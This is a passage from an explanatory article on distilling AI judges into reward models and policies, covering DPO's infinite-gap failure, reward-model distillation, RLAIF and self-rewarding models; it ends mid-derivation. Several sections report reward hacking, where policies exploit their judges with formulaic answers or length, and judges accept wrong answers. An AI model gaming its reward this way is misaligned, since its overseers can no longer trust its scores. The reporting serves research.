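The larger judge, Qwen3-8B, wrote a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion and was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. Xie and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each reward, then had GPT-4o grade its answers to 100 new questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.232 before training, 0.594 after training with the larger judge and 0.643 after training with the probe. Judging took 25 hours of computation with the larger judge and 2.3 with the probe. The whole run only fell from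 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging was one of several tasks and ran in parallel.

The difference in quality is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the two grades, 0.523–0.662 and 0.573–0.708, overlap, and each grade comes from a single training run. GPT-4o also supplied both the probe's labels and the final grades, so the probe, unlike the larger judge, was trained to match the grader's standards. Two other checks support the probe, but they don't settle the comparison because neither included the policy trained with the larger judge. Members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

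This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that direct scoring works better. Lee and colleagues used the same judge for both methods, whereas Xie and colleagues compared a student of GPT-4o with a weaker judge and did not test GPT-4o as the direct reward. Direct scoring may still be better when the judge is the same, but a developer who cannot afford to run a strong judge throughout training may do better with a student of that judge than with a weak judge. Xie and colleagues' comparison is closer to the choice most developers face.

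A more accurate student did not always produce a better policy. A probe on Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4o more (0.864) than the smaller probe did, but its policy scored only 0.506. In all eight groups of responses the researchers examined late in training, this probe gave every response more than 0.95. The training algorithm, GRPO, learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question, so the policy could learn almost nothing from these nearly identical rewards.

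### Copying the critique as well

A *generative reward model* writes a critique of two responses before choosing one. The critique helps on tasks such as checking a proof, but training usually rewards only the final choice. Every token of the critique gets the same credit or blame, even in steps that did not affect the choice.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, used on-policy distillation to give feedback on each token. They first trained three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, from the same starting model. A student that also started from that model then wrote its own critiques, and the specialist for the subject gave a probability to every token the student had written. The signal for each token is

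$$a = \log q - \log p$$

where $q$ is the specialist's probability and $p$ the student's. If the specialist gives a token 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the signal is 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the figures are 0.05 and 0.5, the signal is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets a signal from every step of a critique that may run to thousands of tokens.

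The usual alternative is to train one judge by reinforcement learning on all three subjects together, but gains in one subject can then undo gains in another. Across eight sets of benchmarks, Su and colleagues' student was about 5% more accurate on average, in relative terms, than a judge trained that way. On 12 benchmark subsets, the student averaged 79.5%, against 79.1% for the specialists, each tested on its own subject.

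Mathematical critiques were so long that they supplied 63% of the tokens. Without a correction for this, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety. Giving the specialists written criteria for their subjects, which the student did not see, raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened the average critique from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

That length defeats much of the purpose of distilling a judge, because a student that writes thousands of tokens for each comparison is slow. The method also needs the teacher's probability for each of the student's tokens, so in practice the teacher must have open weights and the same vocabulary as the student, which rules out GPT-4o.

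### Errors the student copies and errors it adds

A student that agrees with its judge on most pairs can still be better or worse than the judge at matching people's preferences. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 78% of pairs, and the student agrees with the judge on 90%. If the student's disagreements with the judge are unrelated to the judge's errors, the student agrees with people on about 72% of pairs, because it is right when both are right (70.2%) or when it disagrees with the judge and the judge is wrong (2.2%). The student would reach 88% if it disagreed only on pairs the judge got wrong, and 68% if it disagreed only on pairs the judge got right.

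The student copies the judge's errors that depend on the content of a response. Huang and colleagues tested judges on pairs of responses of equal quality and altered one response in each pair. Adding formatting such as lists or emojis changed Gemma-3 12B's verdict in 10% of cases, and adding unsupported citations changed it in 12.5%. A student can learn to reward lists and citations because they are part of the text it scores.

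The reward model reads one response at a time, so it cannot copy a judge's preference for whichever response comes first. In the same tests, swapping the order of the responses changed 44% of Gemma-3 12B's verdicts. If the order within each pair is random, such verdicts add noise to the reward model's training labels, which partly averages out over many pairs.

Programs are also unaffected by the order of the responses, but some of them awarded points for bullets and numbered lists. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove those bonuses, and the share of verdicts that changed with formatting fell from 23% to 14%. Developers cannot edit a language model's preferences this directly before distilling them.

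The errors a student adds come mainly from its training pairs. Zhou and colleagues point out that two independently written responses differ in length, format and wording as well as quality, so a student can identify the better response from superficial cues. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, shows this effect with "Easy" pairs, in which the better response also has the more elaborate style, and "Hard" pairs, in which the worse one does. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as teacher and Qwen2.5-3B as student.

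| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.4% | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted as a judge | 57.3% | 69.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on GPT-4o's choice of winner | 70.3% | 91.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with RM-Distiller | 79.5% | 86.4% | 32.2% |

Ordinary distillation made the student more accurate than its teacher, GPT-4o, on the Easy pairs but far less accurate on the Hard ones. The student scored 13.6% on the Hard pairs because it chose the more elaborate response nearly every time. GPT-4o has a milder form of the same weakness, but distillation amplified it so much that the student did worse on these pairs than it had before training.

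Zhou and colleagues' main remedy was to make pairs of responses that differ only in quality. The teacher explained what was wrong with the worse response, then corrected it with as few changes as possible. In their example, a response recommends `L[0]` to get the last element of a Python list, and the corrected version changes only that to `L[-1]`. They also kept training the student to predict the teacher's text while it learned to score, to preserve its general language ability. Together with the score gaps, these changes recovered most of the lost performance, and policies trained against the resulting reward models also improved.

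The student's small size does not explain its failure on the Hard pairs. Zhou and colleagues trained the same model in the ordinary way, on the pairs and labels from their source dataset, and it scored 43.2% on the Hard pairs, five points below GPT-4o and about 30 points above the student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on newly generated pairs.

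## How is a reward model distilled into a policy?

Developers usually train a policy on a reward model's preferences by reinforcement learning. In May 2024, Fisch and colleagues at Google proposed a supervised alternative called *reward model distillation*. They have the reward model score a fixed set of responses once, then train the policy until the reward implied by its own probabilities matches those scores. The reward model is the teacher in this method, though it is the student when developers distil a judge into a reward model.

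The reward model can learn from human comparisons instead of AI feedback. One of the team's tests used human comparisons that Anthropic had collected in 2022.

### How DPO goes wrong on single verdicts

Fisch and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Most preference datasets give each pair a single hard label that marks one response, A, as better than the other, B. DPO's loss, like a reward model's, therefore keeps falling as A's implicit reward rises further above B's, and in the limit the policy never produces B.

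They prove this for a simple case, in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every policy that minimises DPO's loss then has an infinite gap on every pair. The value of $\beta$ affects only how fast the gap grows during training.

Losing B altogether can be harmful even though people preferred A, because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Once B's probability is zero, any nonzero probability for A minimizes the loss, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Pal and colleagues, among others, had already seen preferred responses become less likely during DPO training.

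A toy model shows how DPO can move probability from both responses in a training pair to a third response. Suppose a model picks each word independently from a vocabulary of four words, all equally likely at first, and people prefer "Paris is lovely" to "Paris is dull". DPO raises the raw score of "lovely" and lowers that of "dull" by the same amount, but does not change the scores of "Paris" and "is" because both responses contain them. When the two scores reach 4 and −4, the model is about 3,000 times as likely to write the preferred sentence as the other one. But the preferred sentence's own probability has fallen from 1.6% to 0.03%, and the model writes "lovely lovely lovely" 90% of the time. Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that ignore word order, and find that the preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar.

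Real language models share their parameters across all responses, so what they learn from one pair constrains what they can do with another. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that the infinite-gap proof covers only policies without such constraints. Fisch and colleagues had already argued that a policy with billions of parameters, trained on one verdict per pair, comes close to the unconstrained case. The proof is best read as describing a pressure toward larger gaps in real models, which early stopping can limit.

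### A finite target for the policy

The remedy starts from two responses to the same prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the reward model's score $r$ for each. The loss is

$$L = \left( \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) - \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right) \right)^2$$

The first difference is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and the second is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for them. The loss is zero when the two gaps are equal. Zhou and colleagues used a loss of the same form to fit a reward model to a judge's score gaps, but here the loss trains the policy. The pair needs no preference label, since swapping the two responses leaves the loss unchanged.

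The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO, because the loss uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A loss that matched individual scores would need this term.

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. The loss is zero when $0.5 \log(\pi(A)/\pi(B)) = 1$, so the odds of A over B are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. If A and B were the only possible responses, the policy would give A a probability of 88% and B 12%. The table compares this loss with DPO's for a single verdict in A's favour.

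| Gap in the policy's implicit reward | Odds of A over B | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.00005 | 81 |

The reward model may have been trained on the same single verdicts, on which its loss has no finite optimum either. Fisch and colleagues answer that it still returns a finite score for every response. Developers can also choose its size or regularise it without changing the policy. Fisch and colleagues cite two studies that found explicit reward models more accurate than the implicit ones DPO learns.

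### When the loss gives the same answer as RLHF

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the standard RLHF objective, with its KL penalty, for any positive $\beta$. The theorem has four conditions:

- The reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero.
- The training pairs can include any two possible responses to any prompt.
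- Each response has one fixed, finite reward.
- The minimum is over all possible policies, and not only those that a particular network can represent.

The best policy under the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Its implicit gaps therefore equal the reward model's gaps, and its loss is zero on every pair. Any policy with zero loss must have the same probability ratio between every two responses as the best policy. Because each policy's probabilities add up to one, equal ratios mean equal probabilities.

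No real dataset meets the second condition. If the data contain only the pair A and B, the loss is also zero for a policy that produces A 88 times and B 12 times in a hundred million, and nonsense the rest of the time. Distillation removes the infinite gap, but the loss alone does not stop probability from moving to responses outside the data.

The theorem allows the reward to come from any function, whether or not the Bradley–Terry formula fits it, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. In DPO, the policy is also the reward model, so the two have the same size.

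The theorem also covers identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as a more robust alternative to DPO. IPO is the special case in which the winner of each pair has a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Fisch and colleagues found that, with these fixed rewards, an extra preference can weaken a ranking it should strengthen. If people prefer A to B and B to C, IPO sets a target gap of 1 for each pair, which puts A 2 points above C. Adding a preference for A over C sets a target gap of 1 for that pair too. The three targets conflict, and the best compromise shrinks the gap between A and C to 1.33. A reward model that scores A, B and C separately avoids the conflict, because its gap between A and C always equals the sum of the other two gaps.

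Training takes little more compute than DPO. Scoring a response is much faster than generating one, and developers can score the whole dataset in parallel before training starts. However, the reward model never scores the responses the policy generates during training.

### Training against several reward models

A single reward model may be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. Fisch and colleagues therefore also consider a family $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and look for the policy that does best in the worst case:

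$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For each reward model, the first two terms measure how far the policy's average score exceeds the reference model's. The objective uses only the smallest improvement across the family of reward models. A family that is too small may contain no good reward model, but if it is too large, almost any change to the policy will score badly under some member, so the policy will not change.

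Nobody can easily train on that formula with a fixed dataset, so they derive a substitute:

$$L = \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} L_{\text{distill}}(r, \pi) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The policy now has to match only one member of the family, whichever is closest to it on the current batch of examples. The second term adds caution through a KL divergence that runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. This divergence grows large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference model often produces, so it counteracts the fall in probability that the distillation loss permits. In the team's tests, the term reduced this fall for preferred responses.

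The derivation has a gap because it swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum. The swap is valid if the family of reward models contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a short list of models. Suppose one reward model scores A a point above B, another scores B a point above A, and the reference model finds them equally likely. Moving towards either response lowers the score under one of the reward models, so the cautious policy is the reference model. The policy given by the theorem is instead fitted to only one of the two reward models. Support for the substitute loss therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

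### Summaries with a planted length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested four variants on the Reddit summarisation task. The makers of the chatbot Zephyr had already used the name "distilled DPO" for ordinary DPO on a judge's labels.

| Variant | Reward models | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled DPO (d-DPO) | One | Distillation |
| Pessimistic DPO (p-DPO) | None | DPO plus the KL term |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO (dp-DPO) | One | Distillation plus the KL term |
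| Ensemble DPO (e-DPO) | Five | Distillation plus the KL term |

They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons and relabeled every pair with it, so that they knew the true reward in the experiment. The oracle chose the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won 20%, 30%, and up to 80% of the time in steps of 10 points. In the sets below 50%, a policy could wrongly learn that short summaries are better. All the reward models and policies started from PaLM 2 XS.

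When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three variants that used distillation earned a higher average reward from the oracle than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, d-DPO did best and again significantly outperformed DPO and IPO. Plain DPO with the KL term did not match the distilled variants, which suggests that the reward model's scores mattered more than the KL term.

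To build the ensemble, the researchers had to know that length was the problem, which a developer usually would not know. They trained its five reward models on subsets of the data in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. During training, the policy mostly matched reward models whose length bias ran opposite to that of its own data. An ensemble of copies of one reward model, saved at different points in training, brought no gain. The researchers also tuned the settings separately for each method and training set, and the best value of $\beta$ changed with the bias.

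Most of the advantage disappeared with unbiased data. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, preferred the d-DPO and DPO policies equally often, 48.2% of the time each, and the rest were ties. The ensemble won 49.7% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Against the policy before this training, the ensemble won 65.8%, d-DPO 65.6% and DPO 64.2%. Distillation is therefore useful mainly as protection against misleading preference data.

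### Who published the loss first?

Fisch and colleagues were the third group to publish this loss in 2024. They credit the other two and describe the work as independent.

The earliest was *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (February 2024). Mao, Li and colleagues objected that DPO and its relatives use only the order of the responses. If a reward model gives three responses 9, 2 and 1.9, these methods treat the small gap between second and third like the large one between first and second. DPO eliminates both $Z(x)$ and the reward by replacing the reward with an expression in the policy's probabilities. Mao and colleagues instead subtract the equations for two responses, which eliminates only $Z(x)$. This gives the same squared loss, except that they divide each reward gap by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, so a gap of 1 counts as 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2.

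Mao and colleagues called their method value-based calibration. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to score 8 or 16 sampled responses to each prompt. They also trained DPO on the same responses, ranked by the same reward model, so the main difference was that the new method used the size of the gaps between reward scores. GPT-4 preferred the new method by 6.5 points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Two doctoral students who read a small sample also preferred it, by 7 points on dialogue and 17 on summaries. The reward model was more accurate on summaries (73.3%) than on dialogue (67.8%), and Mao and colleagues think this explains the larger gain on summaries.

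In April, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, used the squared loss as a replacement for PPO. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy trains on the squared loss, with its own previous version as the reference model.
3. The updated policy starts the next round.

The algorithm doesn't need a value network, the extra model that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict its expected reward. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people, and the table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won.

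| Policy size | Before training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 24.9% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2% | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2% | 68.4% | Not tested | 77.6% | 78.1% |

Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison because it also trained on fresh responses scored by a reward model, but used only which response scored higher. The seven- or eight-point lead over it comes from using the size of the gap between scores. The PPO figure for the largest policy comes from another group's study.

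REBEL's first round is effectively reward-model-to-policy distillation, since the previous policy is the original one. Gao and colleagues ran one such round on Llama 3 8B and compared it with DPO, using the same responses and reward model for both. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, the model's score rose from 22.9% to 48.3%, versus 44.9% for DPO. They also noted that solving the regression perfectly gives the best policy under the KL penalty, which is the core of the later theorem.

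Mao and colleagues were therefore the first to use the loss on a fixed dataset, and Gao and colleagues were the first to use it repeatedly during training. Fisch and colleagues added the name, the theorem's explicit conditions, the training with a family of reward models, and much of the analysis of how DPO fails. They note that another 2024 paper, led by Rafailov, supports the same conclusions about DPO.

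### A test in which plain DPO won

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested the loss as part of a framework that covers many training methods. Each method pulls the policy's implicit reward gaps towards a set of target gaps, and the methods differ in the targets and in how they measure the distance. DPO corresponds to an infinite target gap, and the loss of Fisch and colleagues, listed as "Distill DPO", to a squared distance. A third option converts both gaps to probabilities with the sigmoid and compares those, which in effect trains the policy on the reward model's soft labels. NVIDIA had used that version in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B model.

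To compare the methods cleanly, Sun and colleagues treated one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth. They used it to label the pairs, supply the target scores and evaluate the finished policies. The figures are win rates against the starting policy on prompts like those in training.

| Method, on a fixed dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
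| Soft-label version | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared loss | 63.3% | 72.1% |

The squared loss scored seven to ten points below DPO, even with a perfect teacher. Win rates don't measure how far a policy has moved from the reference model, so they may favour DPO's unlimited target. The shape of the loss may also matter. A squared error puts most weight on the pairs with the largest mismatch, while the soft-label loss barely changes once both probabilities are near certainty. Mao and colleagues rescaled the gaps for each prompt, which could explain part of their better result. There is decent evidence that using the size of the reward gap helps, but the evidence for squaring the error is mixed.

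Sun and colleagues also replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, and trained the policies on their own fresh responses. These policies barely beat the starting one, with win rates of about 57% at 8 billion parameters and 53% at 70 billion. The learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. This is less likely when a policy is distilled from a fixed dataset, because the reward model never has to score unfamiliar text from the policy. But the teacher may still be unreliable, since a developer with only human labels has to train the reward model on them.

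### Repeating the update

Training on reward gaps instead of verdicts also has a theoretical advantage. If a reward model scores A 0.8 above B, verdicts sampled from it will favour A 69% of the time. DPO needs many of these verdicts to estimate the gap, whereas distillation uses the gap directly. Kim and colleagues, who treat reward distillation as a general class of methods, prove that with exact rewards the error can shrink as 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

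They also find a flaw in REBEL's habit of measuring each update from the previous policy. Every round applies the full reward again, so after $K$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy. In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the first round gives A 88%. The second gives it 98%, and after five rounds the odds exceed 22,000 to 1. The policy ends up producing only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Gao and colleagues proved, which concerns the average reward and not the spread of responses.

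A benchmark that measures only reward can therefore show steady progress while the policy collapses. Sun and colleagues also reset the reference model after each round, and their strongest model reached a win rate of 93.8% after three rounds, according to the same judge used to train it. Gao and colleagues saw less benefit on outside tests. Over three rounds with Llama 3 8B, the AlpacaEval score went from 48.3% to 50.0% to 49.7%, while the score on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 34.5 to 30.4 to 30.0. They suspected overfitting to the training prompts.

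Kim and colleagues propose two fixes. The simpler one keeps the original policy as the reference in every round, while the policy still trains on its own latest responses. The other keeps updating the reference each round but subtracts from the reward what the policy has already learned. If the reward gap is 1 and the policy's implicit gap has reached 0.7, the next round trains on only the remaining 0.3. In their experiments, both versions improved steadily from round to round and did better than training on a fixed dataset, whereas existing methods could get worse.

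### Other ways to keep the gap finite

Later researchers have also tackled DPO's weakness without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes training several policies on different parts of the preference data, treating each one's implicit reward as an independent estimate of the true reward, and giving each response the lowest of these estimates. The unknown $Z(x)$ is again a problem because it differs between policies, so the method subtracts each policy's average implicit reward on responses that were not in its own training data. This resembles the ensemble of Fisch and colleagues, with policies in place of reward models.

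In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that losses built on an implicit reward, such as DPO's, regularise the policy poorly. They propose a training objective that doesn't use one.

The matching idea has meanwhile spread beyond text, to the diffusion models that generate images. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) includes a version that compares several candidates at once. It converts the rewards of $K$ candidates into shares that add up to one, and trains the model's implicit rewards to give the same shares:

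$$q_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

The weights $w_i$ can correct for how the candidates were sampled. With two equally weighted candidates, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the shares are again 88% and 12%. Dividing by the sum cancels $Z(x)$ for any number of candidates, as subtraction does for two.

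## Is learning from AI feedback itself distillation?

In canonical RLAIF, the reward model learns from the judge and the policy learns from the reward model, so one could describe the whole method as distillation in two stages. Lee and colleagues call only the first stage distillation.

The argument for using the term "distillation" broadly enough to cover learning from AI feedback is that the judge is usually the stronger model and its preferences end up in the weaker one. Lambert's *Lecture 7* (2026) gives the everyday meaning of distillation as training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, and the judge's verdicts are outputs in this sense.

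There are two objections to classifying learning from AI feedback as distillation. First, the judge indicates which response was better but doesn't supply an improved one, so the policy has to find it by itself. Second, the judge need not be stronger than the policy. When Lee and colleagues tried direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and the policy still improved.

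The disagreement is partly testable. If learning from AI feedback is an indirect way of copying the judge, then training the policy on the judge's own responses should work at least as well, and feedback from a judge no better than the policy should not improve it.

### A company's definition

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek sought, among other things, grading against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic's use of "distillation" therefore includes rewarding a policy with a stronger model's grades.

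Anthropic attributed the accounts using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It counted over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, compared with 13 million for MiniMax, but doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's were for grading. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post on Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls DeepSeek's use "quite small". The accusation shows how a leading developer uses the word "distillation", but it isn't evidence about whether a policy trained on grades comes to resemble the grader.

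### When the judge also writes the answers

Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested the prediction about copying in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They had noticed that developers following popular recipes for open models fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then improved it with feedback from GPT-4. The gain from the second step might come from learning from feedback or from the switch to a stronger model.

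Their feedback pipeline used prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations:

1. They fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. For each of the other prompts, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model.
3. The fine-tuned model trained on these verdicts with DPO.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, and separately on GPT-4's. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. GPT-4 then judged each finished model's responses to 805 new prompts against those of an older GPT-3 model.

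Feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5, though Llama 7B gained much less. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the feedback pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations in step 1, the feedback in steps 2 and 3 added little or nothing over imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses, ranked by quality. A strong teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. The student that copied the teacher ended up with a higher average reward than the one that learned from feedback on its own responses, because those included almost no good responses to reinforce. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, it also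 wrote one answer in every labelled pair, so the pairs did include good responses.

The base model's limits may matter more. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs built with its own responses, and 68.5% when trained on pairs built with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set.

The grader, GPT-4, may have favoured imitation, because the imitating models had learned to write like GPT-4 and Lambert notes research finding that language models prefer their own text. But Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 both to give feedback and to grade the results, to give feedback its best chance, so the bias could run either way. They also limit their claim to instruction following and leave open whether feedback does more for safety. Within those limits, the experiment supports the distillation view, because much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using GPT-4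 at the second step instead of the first.

### Learning from two weak answers

Imitation limits how good a student can become, since one that copies a weaker model's answers tends to get worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tests whether learning from comparisons has the same limit.

One experiment counted the bold headings in a model's responses. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 per response. After fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1 and made almost every word a heading. When the response with two headings was preferred instead, the average fell to 1.1. The model had learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, and it went beyond the number in either example.

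The idea came partly from an earlier pilot study that used UltraFeedback, the dataset GPT-4 had scored, without the responses from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

DPO produced small gains, but imitating the same winning responses made the model much worse. The model benefited from the contrast between the better and the worse response, which copying the winning text can't provide.

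Geng and colleagues used no AI judge in their largest experiment. Tülu 3, an open recipe, collects responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always marked the larger model's response as the winner. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, their policy matched Tülu 3's on 11 benchmarks, so GPT-4o's scores on stronger models' responses gave no advantage on those tests.

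This result goes against the idea that the policy's gains must come from a stronger model. It is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding because their setup included a strong model's answers to imitate, which Geng and colleagues deliberately left out. Geng and colleagues also found that the preferred responses must not be much worse than what the policy can already write.

### A model that grades itself

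The hardest case for the distillation view is a policy that is its own judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built one from Llama 2 70B at Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of answering and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then went as follows:

1. The model wrote four responses to each new prompt.
2. The same model graded each response out of 5, three times, and the researchers averaged the grades.
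3. The highest- and lowest-graded responses formed a pair, unless they tied.
4. The model trained on the pairs with DPO, and the result started the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The table shows the model's results before the first round and after each round. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
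|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length in characters or tokens, as reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge without any further examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is because judging is a form of instruction following. They also found that adding only the good responses to the training data, as imitation would, did not help, whereas training on the pairs did. Geng and colleagues later found the same contrast.

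Responses more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the improvement because graders tend to favour longer ones. The model gained little in mathematics and reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues think the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Their own blind evaluation of responses to 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4's grades, but they tested only three versions of the model in a single setting.

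The loop also relied on other models and people. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts, Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training, and the grading examples agreed with human rankings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise notes that many self-trained judges still depend on human-written prompts, initial supervised training, or a grading format that people designed.

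Later experiments relied less on outside help. Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, used number puzzles and integration problems, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote practice problems, solved them and graded its own solutions, and improved by 8% without any reference answers. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged itself did almost as well as one trained with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters. If the policy were absorbing a stronger judge's superior ability, the larger judges should have produced clearly better results.

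A policy that judges its own answers can also learn to exploit its judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the policy had learned to write formulaic solutions that made its own judge answer "Yes". Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that other models accept the errors too. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of them, even though acceptance required a unanimous vote. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict cut this to 1.2%.

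So a policy can learn from its own feedback, without a better model, if it recognises good responses more reliably than it writes them. One could call this distilling the model's judgement into its writing, but "distillation" would then cover any training on a model's output and would no longer imply that a weaker model is learning to match a stronger one.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning

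The reverse question, whether distillation can be reinforcement learning, has a clearer answer, because much of it can be derived algebraically. Ordinary distillation of a language model is not reinforcement learning, because the student takes no actions and receives no reward. It learns to predict text the teacher wrote, which minimises the KL divergence from the teacher to the student.

*On-policy distillation* reverses the direction. The student writes the responses, and training minimises the divergence from the student $\pi$ to the teacher $\pi_T$:

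$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_T(y \mid x)\big]$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising its negative, which splits into two parts:

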